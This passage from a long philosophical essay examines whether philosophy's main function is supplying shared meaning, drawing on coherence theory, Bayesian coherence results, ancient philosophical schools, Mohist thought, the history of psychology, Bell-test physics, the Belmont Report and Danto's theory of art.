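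The links are the same throughout, so the result depends on the bonuses. In science, Thagard and Verbeurgt would give the bonuses to the results of observation and experiment. They don't hold a coherence theory of truth. They think a world independent of human minds best explains why scientists can repeat one another's experiments and why experiments often fail. Since that world helps cause the observations, a theory that coheres with them has some chance of matching the world. They admit that this connection is harder to make in ethics, though facts about the world can support some of the beliefs that a moral view relies on.

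On Leventov's standard, some bonuses can come from science, and others come from the texts a philosopher selects. In the trolley example, a philosopher who selects Bentham and Mill gives a bonus to U, and one who selects Kant may give it to R. Leventov says the selection is arbitrary. If it is, the verdict will also be arbitrary where science favours neither side, however carefully the philosopher works out what coheres with what.

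Even with the bonuses fixed, it can be very hard to find the most coherent view. There are 16 ways to accept or reject four elements, but about 1.27 × 10³⁰ ways for 100. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for solving it would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof uses a member of that family called MAX CUT, the task of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest possible total weight. A coherence problem with only negative links is the same task.

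Fast approximations exist, and one guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible score. But a set of beliefs can score well and still be very different from the best set. With the first pair of bonuses, accepting R and B scores 10 out of a possible 11, or about 91%, even though it reverses the best answer on every element. Blokpoel and van Rooij add that no fast method can guarantee getting all but a fixed number of elements right, unless computer scientists are wrong about this whole family of problems.

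People may use a cruder method, taking one element at a time and placing it where it fits best with those they have already considered. Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest that this partly describes human reasoning, but say that psychologists would need to test it. With the first pair of bonuses, someone who considers the elements in the order S, U, R, B accepts U and S, while someone who considers them in the order B, R, U, S accepts R and B. Two people could therefore accept opposite moral theories because one of them considered the footbridge case first.

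The model can also represent only conflicts between pairs of statements, as Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge, so it leaves out a kind of conflict that is common in philosophy. The problem of evil, for example, involves three statements: God is all-powerful, God is perfectly good, and evil exists. Any two of them seem compatible, and the difficulty comes from holding all three.

### Does more coherence make truth more likely?

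Someone can reject the coherence theory of truth and still treat coherence as a sign of truth. Courts do this when several witnesses of doubtful reliability tell matching stories. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, says that this works only if each witness has some credibility alone and the witnesses are independent. If they agreed on a story beforehand, its coherence is no evidence that it is true. Two mathematical results suggest that, even with independent and credible witnesses, a more coherent set of reports is not necessarily more likely to be true, other things being equal.

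The first is by Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*. They imagine independent sources that are all equally reliable, each reporting one statement. Reliability runs from 0, for a source that is no better than chance, to 1, for a source that never reports a falsehood. For three statements, the probability that all are true, given the reports, is

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³),

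where x is 1 minus the reliability, and a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the probabilities, before any reports, that exactly none, one, two or three of the statements are false. Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of statements:

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, given reports with reliability 0.9 | All true, given reports with reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
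| Second set | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

When the sources are good, two of them are unlikely to be wrong together, so the main risk is that exactly one statement is false. This is more likely in the first set, so the second does better. When the sources are poor, two errors are much more plausible, and the 0.70 counts against the second set.

The coherence of a set is supposed to depend on what the statements say, and shouldn't change with the quality of the sources. If the first set is more coherent, then more coherence goes with less probability when the sources are good. If the second is more coherent, the same thing happens when they are poor. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that these four assumptions can't all be true:

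- The coherence of a set depends only on the probabilities of its statements and their combinations.
- Sets of any size can be more or less coherent.
- For any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other.
- More coherence means more probable truth, other things being equal.

They think the third is the weakest, because some sets may not be comparable. Olsson objects that they have missed another way to avoid the contradiction, which is to use a measure that rates these two sets as equally coherent.

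Olsson's own result is about witnesses who agree completely. Each witness is either perfectly reliable or just guessing, and nobody knows which. A guesser names the right or wrong culprit with whatever probability the accusation had to begin with. If h is the probability of the accusation before any reports, and r is the probability that a given witness is reliable, its probability after two matching reports is

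(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h)).

Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects. In one case, two witnesses both say "Steve did it", which had a 10% chance of being true before they spoke. In another, both say "Steve, Martin or David did it", which had a 30% chance. If each witness has a 50% chance of being reliable, the formula gives 93% for the first accusation and 89% for the second. Two guessers would rarely both name Steve, so the witnesses' agreement on him is strong evidence. But if each witness has only a 10% chance of being reliable, the figures are 33% and 45%. The vaguer accusation comes out ahead because the witnesses are probably guessing and it was more likely from the start.

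A measure that ranks either pair of reports as more coherent will therefore be misleading in one of these situations. A measure that gives both pairs the same score avoids this, but it doesn't help us tell which accusation is more probable. Olsson proves that, in scenarios of this kind, every coherence measure that depends only on the probabilities of what the witnesses say has one of these two faults. He offers no proof that the same is true of Thagard's approach, but he doubts that it would avoid both faults, because the probability of a story depends heavily on facts about its sources that aren't part of the story.

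Both results depend on what the comparison holds fixed. Bovens and Hartmann's example fixes both the reliability of the sources and the prior probability that all the statements are true. Olsson fixes only reliability. Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, argues that other plausible conditions avoid the first result. Olsson himself has given a tentative, qualified defence of an early measure of coherence, using Carnap's method of explication.

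Agreement among philosophical texts is weaker evidence than agreement among the witnesses in these models, because philosophers read one another and often choose texts that already agree. A hundred coherent books by followers of one teacher may therefore be little better evidence than one book. Incoherence is more informative, since statements that contradict one another can't all be true. A philosopher can check for coherence to find mistakes without assuming that the most coherent story is correct.

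### What is distinctive about philosophy?

Philosophy may supply shared meaning, but so do novels, religions and national histories. A history of a struggle for independence can give citizens common heroes and a reason to make sacrifices for one another. Leventov can count religion as a kind of philosophy, but if he also counted novels and national histories, "philosophy" would cover almost any story that people live by.

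He could reply that a function can be philosophy's most important one without being unique to it, just as bread is mainly for feeding people even though rice feeds them too. This defends the ranking well, but it leaves open what makes something philosophy. The ranking is also less secure if importance means what the world would lose if philosophy alone disappeared. People could still get a common purpose from their religion or their country's history, but it is less clear who would study what knowledge is.

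A defender might say instead that philosophers supply shared meaning through argument, which novelists mostly don't use. *Is Philosophy All About the Meaning of Life?* points out that lawyers, politicians and journalists argue too, and that some recognisable philosophy contains surprisingly little argument. If philosophers' arguments only make the story more persuasive, philosophy is hard to tell apart from skilful advocacy. If they are meant to remove errors, philosophers are also trying to get something right, as the truth-directed accounts say.

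Rorty thought that tradition is enough to set philosophy apart, as a kind of writing united by discussion of Plato, Kant and others in that tradition. The essay replies that a history book could mention the same names, and that the earliest Greek philosophers typically wrote without mentioning other philosophers. It adds that when philosophers from different cultures first met, they recognised familiar topics, such as the nature of time or the principles of moral conduct, without knowing one another's names for reference. This is good evidence against Rorty, but it doesn't rule out the shared-meaning account. A European reading Laozi for the first time could have recognised both a familiar topic and a text meant to guide people's lives.

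### The meaning of life as philosophy's subject

The essay argues that the question of the meaning of life unites philosophy. It says philosophy is "all about" this question only in the loose sense that football is all about scoring goals, so philosophers can also study many other things.

The argument starts from people's habit of explaining an activity's purpose by placing it in a wider context, such as a career or the good of a society. Sooner or later they look for the purpose of life as a whole in the same way. This leads to metaphysics, because they need a view about what reality is ultimately like, and to the theory of knowledge, because many traditions have held that ultimate reality lies beyond what people can perceive. Their conclusions then affect how they think they should live. Plato's philosophy contains all of this. He thought that perfect forms, which only reason can grasp,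 lie behind the world of the senses, and that philosophers who know them should tell others how to live.

The account explains why the same people have so often studied both reality and right conduct. It explains technical subjects such as logic less well, since they belong to philosophy because philosophers like Russell used them on the older problems. The essay also grants that most philosophers can safely ignore the meaning of life in their own work. It offers no survey showing that the public associates philosophy with the meaning of life, though its argument doesn't depend on public opinion.

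This differs from the shared-meaning account because the essay separates the meaning of life from what it calls social meaningfulness. Susan Wolf, Thaddeus Metz and other recent philosophers start with lives that seem clearly meaningful, such as those of Mandela, Picasso and Einstein, and ask what makes them so, which the essay says is a different question. Tolstoy's achievements had given his life a great deal of social meaning, but he still wondered whether it had any meaning at all. If human life has no wider purpose, Mandela's life was as meaningless in the traditional sense as anyone else's.

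The shared meaning that Leventov describes is closer to the social kind. A political movement can give its members a common purpose without settling whether human life has one. Someone can think about the meaning of life alone and reach an answer that nobody else wants to hear. The essay's author thinks that life has no meaning. If that is correct, philosophers have a true answer to the question that unites their subject. It doesn't sound like a promising basis for a common purpose, although the French existentialists drew ethical conclusions from a similar view.

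## Historical evidence from philosophical schools and from the sciences

For about a thousand years, many Greeks and Romans who took up philosophy joined a school, such as the Stoics or the Epicureans, and tried to live as it taught. Pierre Hadot, a French historian of ancient thought, argued that ancient philosophy was mainly this way of life. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Hadot (1922-2010)*, he held that the schools' practices and writings aimed primarily to shape students, rather than only inform them. If he is right, ancient philosophers did very nearly what the shared-meaning account describes.

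Hadot called the practices spiritual exercises. He used the term for anything, from meditation to research, that people did to change how they saw the world and how they lived.

### A Stoic exercise and an Epicurean one

The Stoics practised picturing misfortunes in advance. Epictetus, a former slave who taught Stoicism around the year 100, gives the everyday example of a trip to the public baths. He advises reminding yourself before you go that people there splash, shove, insult one another and steal, and telling yourself that you want both to bathe and to keep your mind in good order. Then, if someone shoves you, you have already decided which of the two matters more.

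Stoics did the same with poverty, illness and death. They pictured the event as if it were happening and asked whether it depended on their own choices. If it didn't, they told themselves it wasn't an evil. They also memorised short maxims so they would have an answer ready when something went wrong.

The exercise depends on the Stoic doctrine that only a person's character and choices are truly good or bad, and that everything else happens as part of a rational order in nature. Someone who believes this can end the exercise by accepting what they have pictured. Most people who picture the death of their child conclude that it would be terrible, and without the doctrine the exercise is hard to tell apart from worrying.

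The Epicureans also wanted peace of mind, but they gave almost the opposite advice. They thought dwelling on future misfortunes was a mistake, and they trained themselves to focus on pleasures, including remembered ones. An Epicurean in pain would repeat a maxim, "Short if it's severe; light if it's long", and then think of something good. Diogenes Laertius, an ancient biographer of philosophers, quotes a letter that Epicurus wrote on the last day of his life. Epicurus says that his bladder and bowels hurt as much as they could, and that he is countering the pain with the joy of remembering conversations with his friend.

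This exercise also depends on a doctrine. Epicurus taught that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, so a happy memory is worth having and isn't merely a distraction. He also taught that the world consists of atoms moving in empty space, that the gods don't interfere in it, and that the soul breaks up at death. A dying Epicurean therefore had no punishment to fear. Epicurus said people should study the heavens only for peace of mind.

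Members of Epicurus's school lived by these ideas together, sharing meals, correcting one another's faults and honouring him as a saviour. The existence claim requires only an example of a group that drew a common purpose from philosophy, and the school is a good one.

### Did the motivation depend on truth?

In *Introduction on Philosophy as a Way of Life*, the opening chapter of *Pursuits of Wisdom*, Cooper (2012) objects that Hadot makes the ancient philosophers too religious. The earliest evidence Hadot can cite for spiritual exercises comes from Seneca, who wrote more than four centuries after Socrates died. Seneca reviewed his behaviour every night before he slept, but he describes this as the habit of one Roman teacher. Cooper infers that the habit was still new.

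His main objection is about what moved people to act. In his view, Socrates and his successors assumed that reason itself motivates people, that philosophy perfects reason, and that anyone who fully understood what is good would act on it. Socrates argued for this roughly as follows:

1. People do something only if, at that moment, they think it is the best thing to do.
2. Anger, fear and desire can make a bad choice look like the best one for a while.
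3. Someone who fully understood what is valuable wouldn't fall for such appearances.
4. So that person would always act well.

On this view, a second slice of cake seems best to a dieter at the moment they take it, so they aren't acting against their own judgement.

In his lectures *Ancient Philosophies as Ways of Life* (2012), Cooper distinguishes living *in accordance with* a philosophy from living *from* it. Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, reportedly gives a quarter of his salary to relieve poverty because his principles require it. Cooper says the ancients followed their principles just as seriously, but also expected philosophical understanding to produce every choice directly, including choices unrelated to moral duty. Socrates refused to escape from prison because he had concluded that escaping would be unjust, and he needed no further practice to give him the resolve to stay.

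This makes it hard to sharply contrast truth with motivation. Leventov could still ask separately why people do philosophy and whether its statements are true, but members of a school couldn't have separated the two questions in their own case. The doctrine motivated them because they believed it, and they believed it largely because of the arguments. A Stoic who came to see the rational order of nature as just a helpful story would have lost the main reason for staying calm.

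However, the doctrine didn't have to be true. The Stoics believed that providence governs the world, the Epicureans denied it, and both schools had followers for centuries. Cooper accepts that at least some of the schools were wrong. He suggests that the ancients might have replied that a false philosophy can't hold anyone steady, since doubts will surface at a bad moment. Researchers can look for signs of this in present-day readers, but ancient writers left no figures on how often followers lapsed.

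Other scholars think Cooper asks too much of reason. *What is Philosophy as a Way of Life?*, a reply to him, argues that even the philosophers he relies on didn't expect people to live well by argument alone. In the *Republic*, Plato gives the future guardians of his ideal city years of music and physical training so that their emotions and appetites will follow their reason. Aristotle compares a student's soul to soil that needs preparing before sowing, and he thinks adults have to keep up their good habits. In Plato's *Symposium*, the politician Alcibiades admits that Socrates is right about how he should live, but slips back into his old ways whenever he leaves Socrates' company.

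Alcibiades is a good counterexample to the idea that being convinced is enough, although Socrates could say that Alcibiades had only an opinion, not real understanding. The case also supports the "shared" part of the shared-meaning account, because when Alcibiades is alone he seems to lack the company rather than the argument. Cooper concedes that an Epicurean needed only to feel firmly convinced of the doctrine, without understanding the reasons for it.

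Part of the dispute is about words. Kamtekar (2014), in *Pursuits of Wisdom*, a review of Cooper's book, points out that Hadot took his examples of spiritual exercises from lists that include research and thorough investigation, so reasoning was one of the exercises. She adds that much of the surviving evidence about Stoicism comes from later writers, which weakens the complaint that Hadot relies on them. She thinks neither Hadot nor Cooper emphasises enough how committed ancient philosophers were to finding the truth about the world.

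The Sceptics are a harder case for anyone who thinks that a school needed a doctrine its members believed. *What is Ancient Philosophy?*, a review of Hadot's book of the same name, explains that they recommended suspending belief as the way to reach their goal. They set the arguments for and against a claim side by side until neither seemed stronger, and reported that calm followed. They shared a method and a goal, but had no story about the world that they all took to be true. They still couldn't ignore the quality of the arguments, because a Sceptic who found one side clearly better would have had to look for stronger arguments on the other side or give up the calm.

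### The Mohists and the test of usefulness

The Greek schools mostly argued that their doctrines were true and expected people to benefit from believing them. In China, the followers of Mozi, who lived in the late fifth century BCE, made benefit an explicit test of a doctrine. The *Mozi*, a collection of the movement's writings, compares judging doctrines without a fixed standard to marking the directions of sunrise and sunset on a turning potter's wheel. It sets out these tests:

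- *Precedent*: does the doctrine agree with what the sage kings of the past did?
- *Observation*: does it agree with what people have seen and heard?
- *Use*: if a government acts on it, do the state and its people benefit?

The Mohists used all of them against fatalism, the belief that fate decides whether people are rich or poor and whether a state is orderly. On precedent, they pointed to the tyrant Jie, who left his kingdom in disorder, and to Tang, who took it over and restored order among the same people. They concluded that the ruler's conduct, not fate, had made the difference. On observation, they said nobody had ever seen fate or heard its voice. On use, they argued that officials and farmers who believed in fate would stop working hard, and the people would go cold and hungry.

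The Mohists also had a theory of where disorder comes from. They said that before there were rulers, everyone had their own norm of what is right, so ten people had ten norms. Each person approved of their own and condemned everyone else's, until even fathers and sons fell out. The Mohists' remedy was for the most worthy man to become ruler and unify the norms, with officials at each level following the level above. This is an early version of the idea that people need a shared outlook, but the Mohists mainly wanted social order, and they used rewards and punishments as well as persuasion.

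The Mohists come closest to separating function from truth when they discuss ghosts. They thought people behaved worse because they had stopped believing in ghosts who reward the good and punish the wicked. They argued that such ghosts exist and cited eyewitness reports. In one, an innocent minister executed by his king returned three years later and shot the king with an arrow in front of thousands of people. The Mohists added that sacrifices to ghosts would be worthwhile even if there were no ghosts, because families and neighbours would still come together to eat and drink.

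The feast is beneficial whether or not the guests believe in ghosts, but the deterrent works only if people think the ghosts are real, because a thief won't be afraid of a ghost he regards as a useful fiction.

How well the Mohists support the shared-meaning account depends on what their tests were for. In *A Daoist Theory of Chinese Thought* (1992), Chad Hansen reads the tests as ways of choosing which words should guide people's behaviour, not of finding out which statements are true. If he is right, the Mohists weren't preferring useful falsehoods to truths, because they weren't using the tests to judge truth. On the more traditional reading, they cared about truth and treated usefulness as one sign of it. Usefulness would then be a rather poor sign, since a false belief in ghosts could keep the peace as well as a true one. The *Mozi* also gives no rule for what to do when the tests give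 conflicting results.

### Questions that left philosophy

Philosophers have also helped to start several sciences, which the shared-meaning account gives no particular reason to expect. Bertrand Russell wrote in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) that once people can get definite knowledge about a subject, they stop calling it philosophy and treat it as a separate science. Astronomy was once part of philosophy, and Newton put "natural philosophy" in the full title of his *Principia*. The questions without definite answers remain and form "the residue which is called philosophy". Other fields therefore get the credit for philosophers' successes, and philosophers seem to make less progress than they do.

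Psychology is one of Russell's examples. In 1786 Immanuel Kant argued that it could never be a proper natural science, because mathematics hardly applies to what people find when they look inward and because observing one's own mind changes it. In the 1830s the physiologist Ernst Weber got around part of this problem by asking people to compare weights. The smallest difference they noticed was roughly a fixed fraction of the weight. For example, someone who can only just tell 102 grams from 100 will need about 204 grams to notice a difference from 200.

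Gustav Fechner, who had been a professor of physics, built a law on this in 1860. He assumed that every just noticeable step adds the same amount of sensation. If each step increases the weight by 2%, the number of steps from a starting weight W₀ to a weight W is

n = ln(W / W₀) / ln(1.02).

It takes about 35 steps to get from 100 grams to 200, and another 35 to get from 200 to 400. On Fechner's assumption, each doubling therefore adds the same amount of felt heaviness.

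Fechner believed that mind and matter are two sides of a single reality, and he hoped that an exact law connecting them would support this philosophical belief. Later psychologists could use his experimental methods, and check that part of his work, without sharing the belief that motivated it.

In 1879 Wilhelm Wundt set up a laboratory for experimental psychology in Leipzig. He was a professor of philosophy, and he named his laboratory's journal *Philosophische Studien* (Philosophical Studies). Experimental psychologists began to win university posts in philosophy, and 107 philosophers signed a statement in 1913 against giving them any more of these posts. Wundt opposed separating the two fields because he thought psychologists still needed philosophy.

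Psychology's separation from philosophy was messier than Russell's description suggests. Psychologists hadn't settled on a method when it happened. In the years before 1913, some laboratories reported that people have thoughts without mental images, others denied it, and neither side could show that the other had looked inward incorrectly. John Watson then proposed that psychologists stop relying on such reports and study behaviour. In 1957 S. S. Stevens argued that Fechner's law was wrong and that a different formula fitted people's judgements better. Competition for jobs, as well as the arrival of definite knowledge, helped to divide the fields.

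Still, the experimenters could settle some questions that earlier philosophers couldn't, such as how small a difference in weight people can notice. Nobody has settled why lifting a weight feels like anything at all, and philosophers still work on this question, as they do on Sellars's problem of the pink ice cube. Even Fechner's measurements depend on the philosophical assumption that just noticeable differences are equal amounts of sensation. His critics objected that he had measured only how well people tell weights apart.

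The sciences are hard to reconcile with the exclusive version of the shared-meaning account. Its defenders could say that the questions psychologists answered were never really philosophical, but that would make the view true by definition, since any question that gets an answer would then not count as philosophical. Russell's pattern has a similar weakness when used to predict progress. People remember astronomy and psychology because those fields succeeded, and forget the questions that philosophers have asked for centuries without founding a science. Philosophers also can't take all the credit for the successes, since Weber was a physiologist and Wundt had trained as a doctor.

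Russell thought some philosophical questions might never be answered, such as whether good and evil matter to the universe or only to human beings. He valued such questions because they free people from beliefs held out of habit. This is nearly the opposite of supplying a shared story, because someone who starts to doubt their community's customs may then share less with it.

### What survived, and what that hides

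Historians can establish that Stoicism guided people's lives, and often how it did so. To conclude that this guidance was the core of philosophy, they would also need a reason to rank it above everything else the Stoics did, including logic and the study of nature. The Middle Ages make that ranking more doubtful. As Cooper summarises Hadot's account, Christianity took over guiding people's lives, and philosophy continued in the universities as a theoretical subject that supported theology. Medieval philosophers kept arguing about many of the same problems, which suggests that philosophy could survive without being anyone's way of life, though one could say it had lost its core.

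The surviving texts also tilt the evidence towards Hadot, because they contain more advice relative to argument than ancient students encountered. Chrysippus, the most important Stoic theorist, wrote more than 700 books, many of them about logic, and not one survives complete. Most of the Stoic works that survive whole come from Seneca, Epictetus and Marcus Aurelius, who wrote or taught mainly about how to live. Epicurus' *On Nature* filled 37 books, of which only charred fragments remain, while his short summaries and maxims survived.

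The Mohist movement had died out by about the second century BCE, and its writings were nearly lost. Of the original 71 chapters of the *Mozi*, 53 survive, mainly because Daoists included the book in their collection of scriptures. Other movements may have had equally explicit tests of usefulness and left no record.

Nearly all this evidence comes from teachers and their rivals, who described what a philosophy was supposed to do for people. Ordinary followers rarely recorded whether it worked. One exception is Diogenes of Oenoanda, a wealthy Epicurean from what is now south-western Turkey, who probably lived in the second century. In old age he paid for a huge inscription of Epicurean teachings, including the physics as well as the advice, on a public wall because he wanted strangers to benefit from them as he had.

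## Case evidence from applied philosophy

Leventov counted most applied philosophy among his examples of shared meaning and motivation, but philosophers could also give the people in a field a true answer, a useful concept or a vocabulary to argue in. What people in the field received is easier to establish in modern cases than in ancient ones, because many of the modern participants left letters and interviews.

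### Physics: from a philosophical quarrel to an experiment

Quantum mechanics is physicists' theory of atoms, electrons and light. It predicts the results of experiments extremely well, but physicists disagree about what it describes. Much of the disagreement is about *entangled* particles, whose measurement results are correlated however far apart they are. The Nobel Prize's *How entanglement has become a powerful tool* (2022) compares them to two balls of opposite colours that a machine throws in opposite directions. If you catch a black ball, you know at once that the other is white. This would be easy to explain if the balls had their colours all along, but on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, both are grey until someone looks at one.

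In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that the theory must be leaving something out. In a simplified form, their argument is:

1. By measuring one particle, a physicist can predict the result of the same measurement on the other with certainty.
2. Measuring the first particle can't affect the second, which is far away.
3. So the second particle's result was already fixed.
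4. Quantum mechanics doesn't mention this fixed result, so it is incomplete.

In 1952 David Bohm published a theory that made the same predictions as quantum mechanics but included hidden variables, facts that quantum mechanics leaves out. Since no experiment could distinguish the two theories, many physicists dismissed the dispute as philosophy. *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory* (Freire, 2006) quotes Wolfgang Pauli, who called Bohm's variables "artificial metaphysics", and Albert Messiah, who wrote in a widely used textbook that experiments could no longer decide the controversy.

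John Bell worked on particle accelerators at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and had been uneasy about quantum mechanics since he was a student. During a leave of absence, he examined step 2 of Einstein's argument, an assumption now known as locality. In *On the Einstein Podolsky Rosen Paradox* (1964), Bell proved that no hidden-variable theory can keep this assumption and still match every prediction of quantum mechanics.

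In 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt adapted Bell's argument for real experiments. Their version works like a game. Two boxes are too far apart to signal to each other during a round. Each box receives question 0 or question 1 at random and answers +1 or −1. The boxes win if their answers match, unless both receive question 1, in which case they win if their answers differ.

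Suppose the boxes carry instructions fixed in advance that win whenever at least one box receives question 0. Then the first box's answer to question 1 matches the second box's answer to question 0. The second box's answer to question 0 also matches the first box's answer to question 0, which matches the second box's answer to question 1. So the boxes give the same answer when both receive question 1, and they lose. No set of instructions can win for more than three of the four combinations of questions, so the boxes can't win more than 75% of the time on average. According to quantum mechanics, boxes containing entangled particles can win about 85% of the time.

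Physicists usually report a score called S. If w is the average proportion of wins over the four combinations, then

S = 8w − 4.

A win rate of 75% gives S = 2, the limit for local hidden variables. The quantum maximum is about 2.83.

Stuart Freedman and Clauser published the first test with pairs of light particles in 1972, and their result agreed with quantum mechanics. Holt and Francis Pipkin, at Harvard, got the opposite result. By 1976 Clauser had repeated the Harvard experiment with slightly different equipment, and Edward Fry and Randall Thompson had run a faster one with a new type of laser. Both results favoured quantum mechanics. In 1982 Alain Aspect and his colleagues switched between measurements while the particles were in flight, so that the settings couldn't influence how the particles left their source.

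Each earlier experiment had left a loophole. Hensen, Bernien and colleagues closed the main ones in a single experiment, reported in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (2015). They used electrons in two diamonds 1.28 kilometres apart in Delft. Light takes 4.27 microseconds to travel that far, and the team chose each question and recorded each answer within that time. They also counted every trial once a separate signal had confirmed that the electrons were ready, so inefficient detectors couldn't bias the sample by missing some results. In 245 trials they found S = 2.42, which corresponds to winning about 80% of the time. If locality held and the answers were fixed in advance, the probability of a result at least this high would be at most 3.9%. This is modest evidence by itself, but it agrees with the earlier experiments, which had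 different weaknesses.

Physicists therefore learned something true from the quarrel, namely that at least one assumption Einstein found natural is wrong. Some of them had wanted a different answer. According to Freire, Clauser hoped to overthrow quantum mechanics, and Shimony put the odds against him at a million to one. Clauser's own experiments twice favoured quantum mechanics. The exclusive version of the shared-meaning account has trouble explaining this, because a story that people merely found coherent or inspiring couldn't have failed in this way.

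Many physicists at the time didn't think Bell's question was physics, though a defender could say it always was, as with the questions that psychologists answered. The physicists' opinion hurt Clauser's career. His former adviser warned potential employers that such experiments were "junk science", and Clauser didn't get a university post, though jobs in physics were also scarce. When Aspect described his planned experiment to Bell, Bell first asked whether he had a permanent position. Still, mathematics and patient laboratory work deserve most of the credit for the answer, and philosophy helped mainly by keeping the question under discussion.

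Philosophy also motivated some of these physicists, although Freire finds that they supported different interpretations of quantum mechanics and agreed on little except that its foundations deserved research. Aspect, for instance, did not object to the standard interpretation, while Clauser distrusted it. Clauser also wanted to shake the world, as many students did during the Vietnam War.

The most widely shared story in physics at the time was that Niels Bohr and the other founders had already settled these matters. This is probably the episode's best evidence for Leventov, because the story let thousands of physicists continue their calculations in good conscience. It also helped them ignore Bell, whose paper had fewer than a dozen citations in its first six years, according to the American Physical Society's *John Stewart Bell Quietly Rings in New Era of Quantum Theory*.

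### Physicists without an agreed interpretation

Bell's theorem excludes only hidden variables that respect locality, so these experiments do not justify the conclusion in the Nobel Prize's account that there are none. Bohm's theory survives because it lets distant particles affect each other instantly. Physicists have kept several other interpretations too.

Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, reports a survey by the journal *Nature*. Its staff e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics, and they also invited people at a meeting for the theory's centenary. They received 1,101 responses, mainly from physicists. The respondents chose the interpretation they thought best:

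| Interpretation | Main idea | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | A particle has no definite properties until someone measures it | 36% |
| Information-based | Quantum states represent what people know, not what exists | 17% |
| Many worlds | Every possible outcome happens, each in its own branch of reality | 15% |
| Bohm's theory | Particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them | 7% |
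| Spontaneous collapse | Spread-out states sometimes become definite without a measurement | 4% |
| Relational | Quantum states describe only how systems relate to one another | 4% |
| Other answers | Including less popular theories, "none" and "no need for one" | About 17% |

*Nature* later said it had wrongly grouped another interpretation, consistent histories, with many worlds. Only about 7% of those contacted replied, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. The exact shares are therefore uncertain. But those who didn't reply probably include many who rarely think about interpretation, and they are unlikely to all share a view that the respondents lacked.

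Even respondents who chose Copenhagen, the most popular interpretation, disagreed about what the mathematical description of a quantum state represents. Among them, 29% thought it represents something real, while 63% thought it was only information about the probabilities of different results. Only 24% of all respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct. The rest considered it adequate, or just the best or most useful one they knew of.

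Nevertheless, physicists all do the same calculations, which engineers rely on to make computer chips. Renato Renner, who studies the foundations of quantum mechanics, told Gibney that nobody would have a quantum computer if everyone were like him. A field can work without agreeing on what its main theory describes. Its members mostly need to agree on how to calculate and what counts as a successful experiment.

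In the survey, 86% of physicists said that attempts to interpret the mathematics in a physical or intuitive way are valuable. Carlton Caves, a theorist at the meeting, found it embarrassing that "we don't have a story to tell people about what reality is". Elise Crull, a philosopher of physics, disagreed. She thinks the variety of interpretations has led to progress and creativity. If Caves is right that people want a common story from the philosophy of physics, then providing one is a function philosophers have so far failed to perform.

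### Medicine: agreement on cases without agreement on reasons

In 1972 the American public learned that government doctors had been observing several hundred Black men with syphilis in Alabama since the 1930s. The doctors had left the disease untreated, even after penicillin became the standard treatment. In 1974 Congress created a national commission to set ethical standards for research on people, and in 1979 the commission published its principles as the Belmont Report:

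- *Respect for persons*: let people decide for themselves, and protect those who are less able to. Researchers should therefore get informed consent.
- *Beneficence*: avoid harming people, and make the likely benefits as large and the likely harms as small as possible. Researchers should therefore weigh risks against benefits.
- *Justice*: share the burdens and benefits of research fairly. Researchers should therefore not choose subjects just because they are poor or easy to control.

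People could see that the Tuskegee syphilis study was wrong without the Belmont Report, but the report's principles help them say what was wrong with it: the doctors deceived the men, denied them a cure and picked them from a group with little power to object.

Albert Jonsen was one of the eleven commissioners, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked for the commission as a consultant. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), they describe how commissioners with very different backgrounds and religious beliefs usually agreed about particular cases but gave different reasons for their judgements. For example, one person might oppose a dangerous experiment on young children because the children can't consent, and another because the harm is too great. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people can be more certain about cases than about principles, and that ethicists should compare hard cases with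 clear ones, as judges often do.

They had a theory to defend, so they weren't neutral witnesses. But if their account is accurate, the commissioners shared judgements about research and didn't need a shared explanation of why it can be wrong. They produced a vocabulary in which people with different reasons could record those judgements, and committees that review research in the United States still use that vocabulary. A religious doctor and a secular lawyer can both write that a study fails on justice without agreeing about where justice comes from.

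K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert attacked this style of ethics in *A Critique of Principlism* (1990). They argued that such principles are little more than headings for topics people should remember to consider. No theory connects them, so they give no answer when they conflict, and people who think they are applying a principle are really deciding on some other basis. The Belmont Report itself illustrates the difficulty. Respect for persons seems to require letting prisoners decide for themselves whether to volunteer for research, but also protecting them from research, since prison may put pressure on them to volunteer.

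Tom Beauchamp, who helped draft the report, defended a similar set of principles with James Childress. They agree that general principles can't settle cases alone. People have to *specify* the principles by turning them into narrower rules, and weigh them against one another when they still conflict. A narrower rule might allow prisoners to volunteer only if refusing can't affect their release or their living conditions.

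This rule is clearly better than the bare principle. But other rules could also fit the principle, and Clouser and Gert can ask how to choose between them. Beauchamp and Childress rely partly on reflective equilibrium, so the result depends on which judgements people hold most firmly, as in the trolley example. On this point the defenders are fairly close to Jonsen and Toulmin.

### Art: a theory that changes what people see

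In the spring of 1964, Andy Warhol exhibited wooden boxes in New York that he had painted and printed to look like the cardboard cartons used to ship Brillo soap pads. From across the room, they could be mistaken for real cartons. The philosopher Arthur Danto visited the exhibition and wondered why Warhol's boxes were art when the cartons in a supermarket storeroom weren't.

Danto answered in *The Artworld* (1964) that to see one of the boxes as art, a person needs some knowledge of the history of art and a theory of what art can be, and that looking harder at the box won't supply them. For centuries people had mostly thought of art as imitation. When painters stopped trying to imitate things well, critics needed a theory on which a painting could be a new object in its own right. Danto thought that only people who had absorbed such changes could see Warhol's box as a work of art, and he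 argued that it couldn't have been one fifty years earlier.

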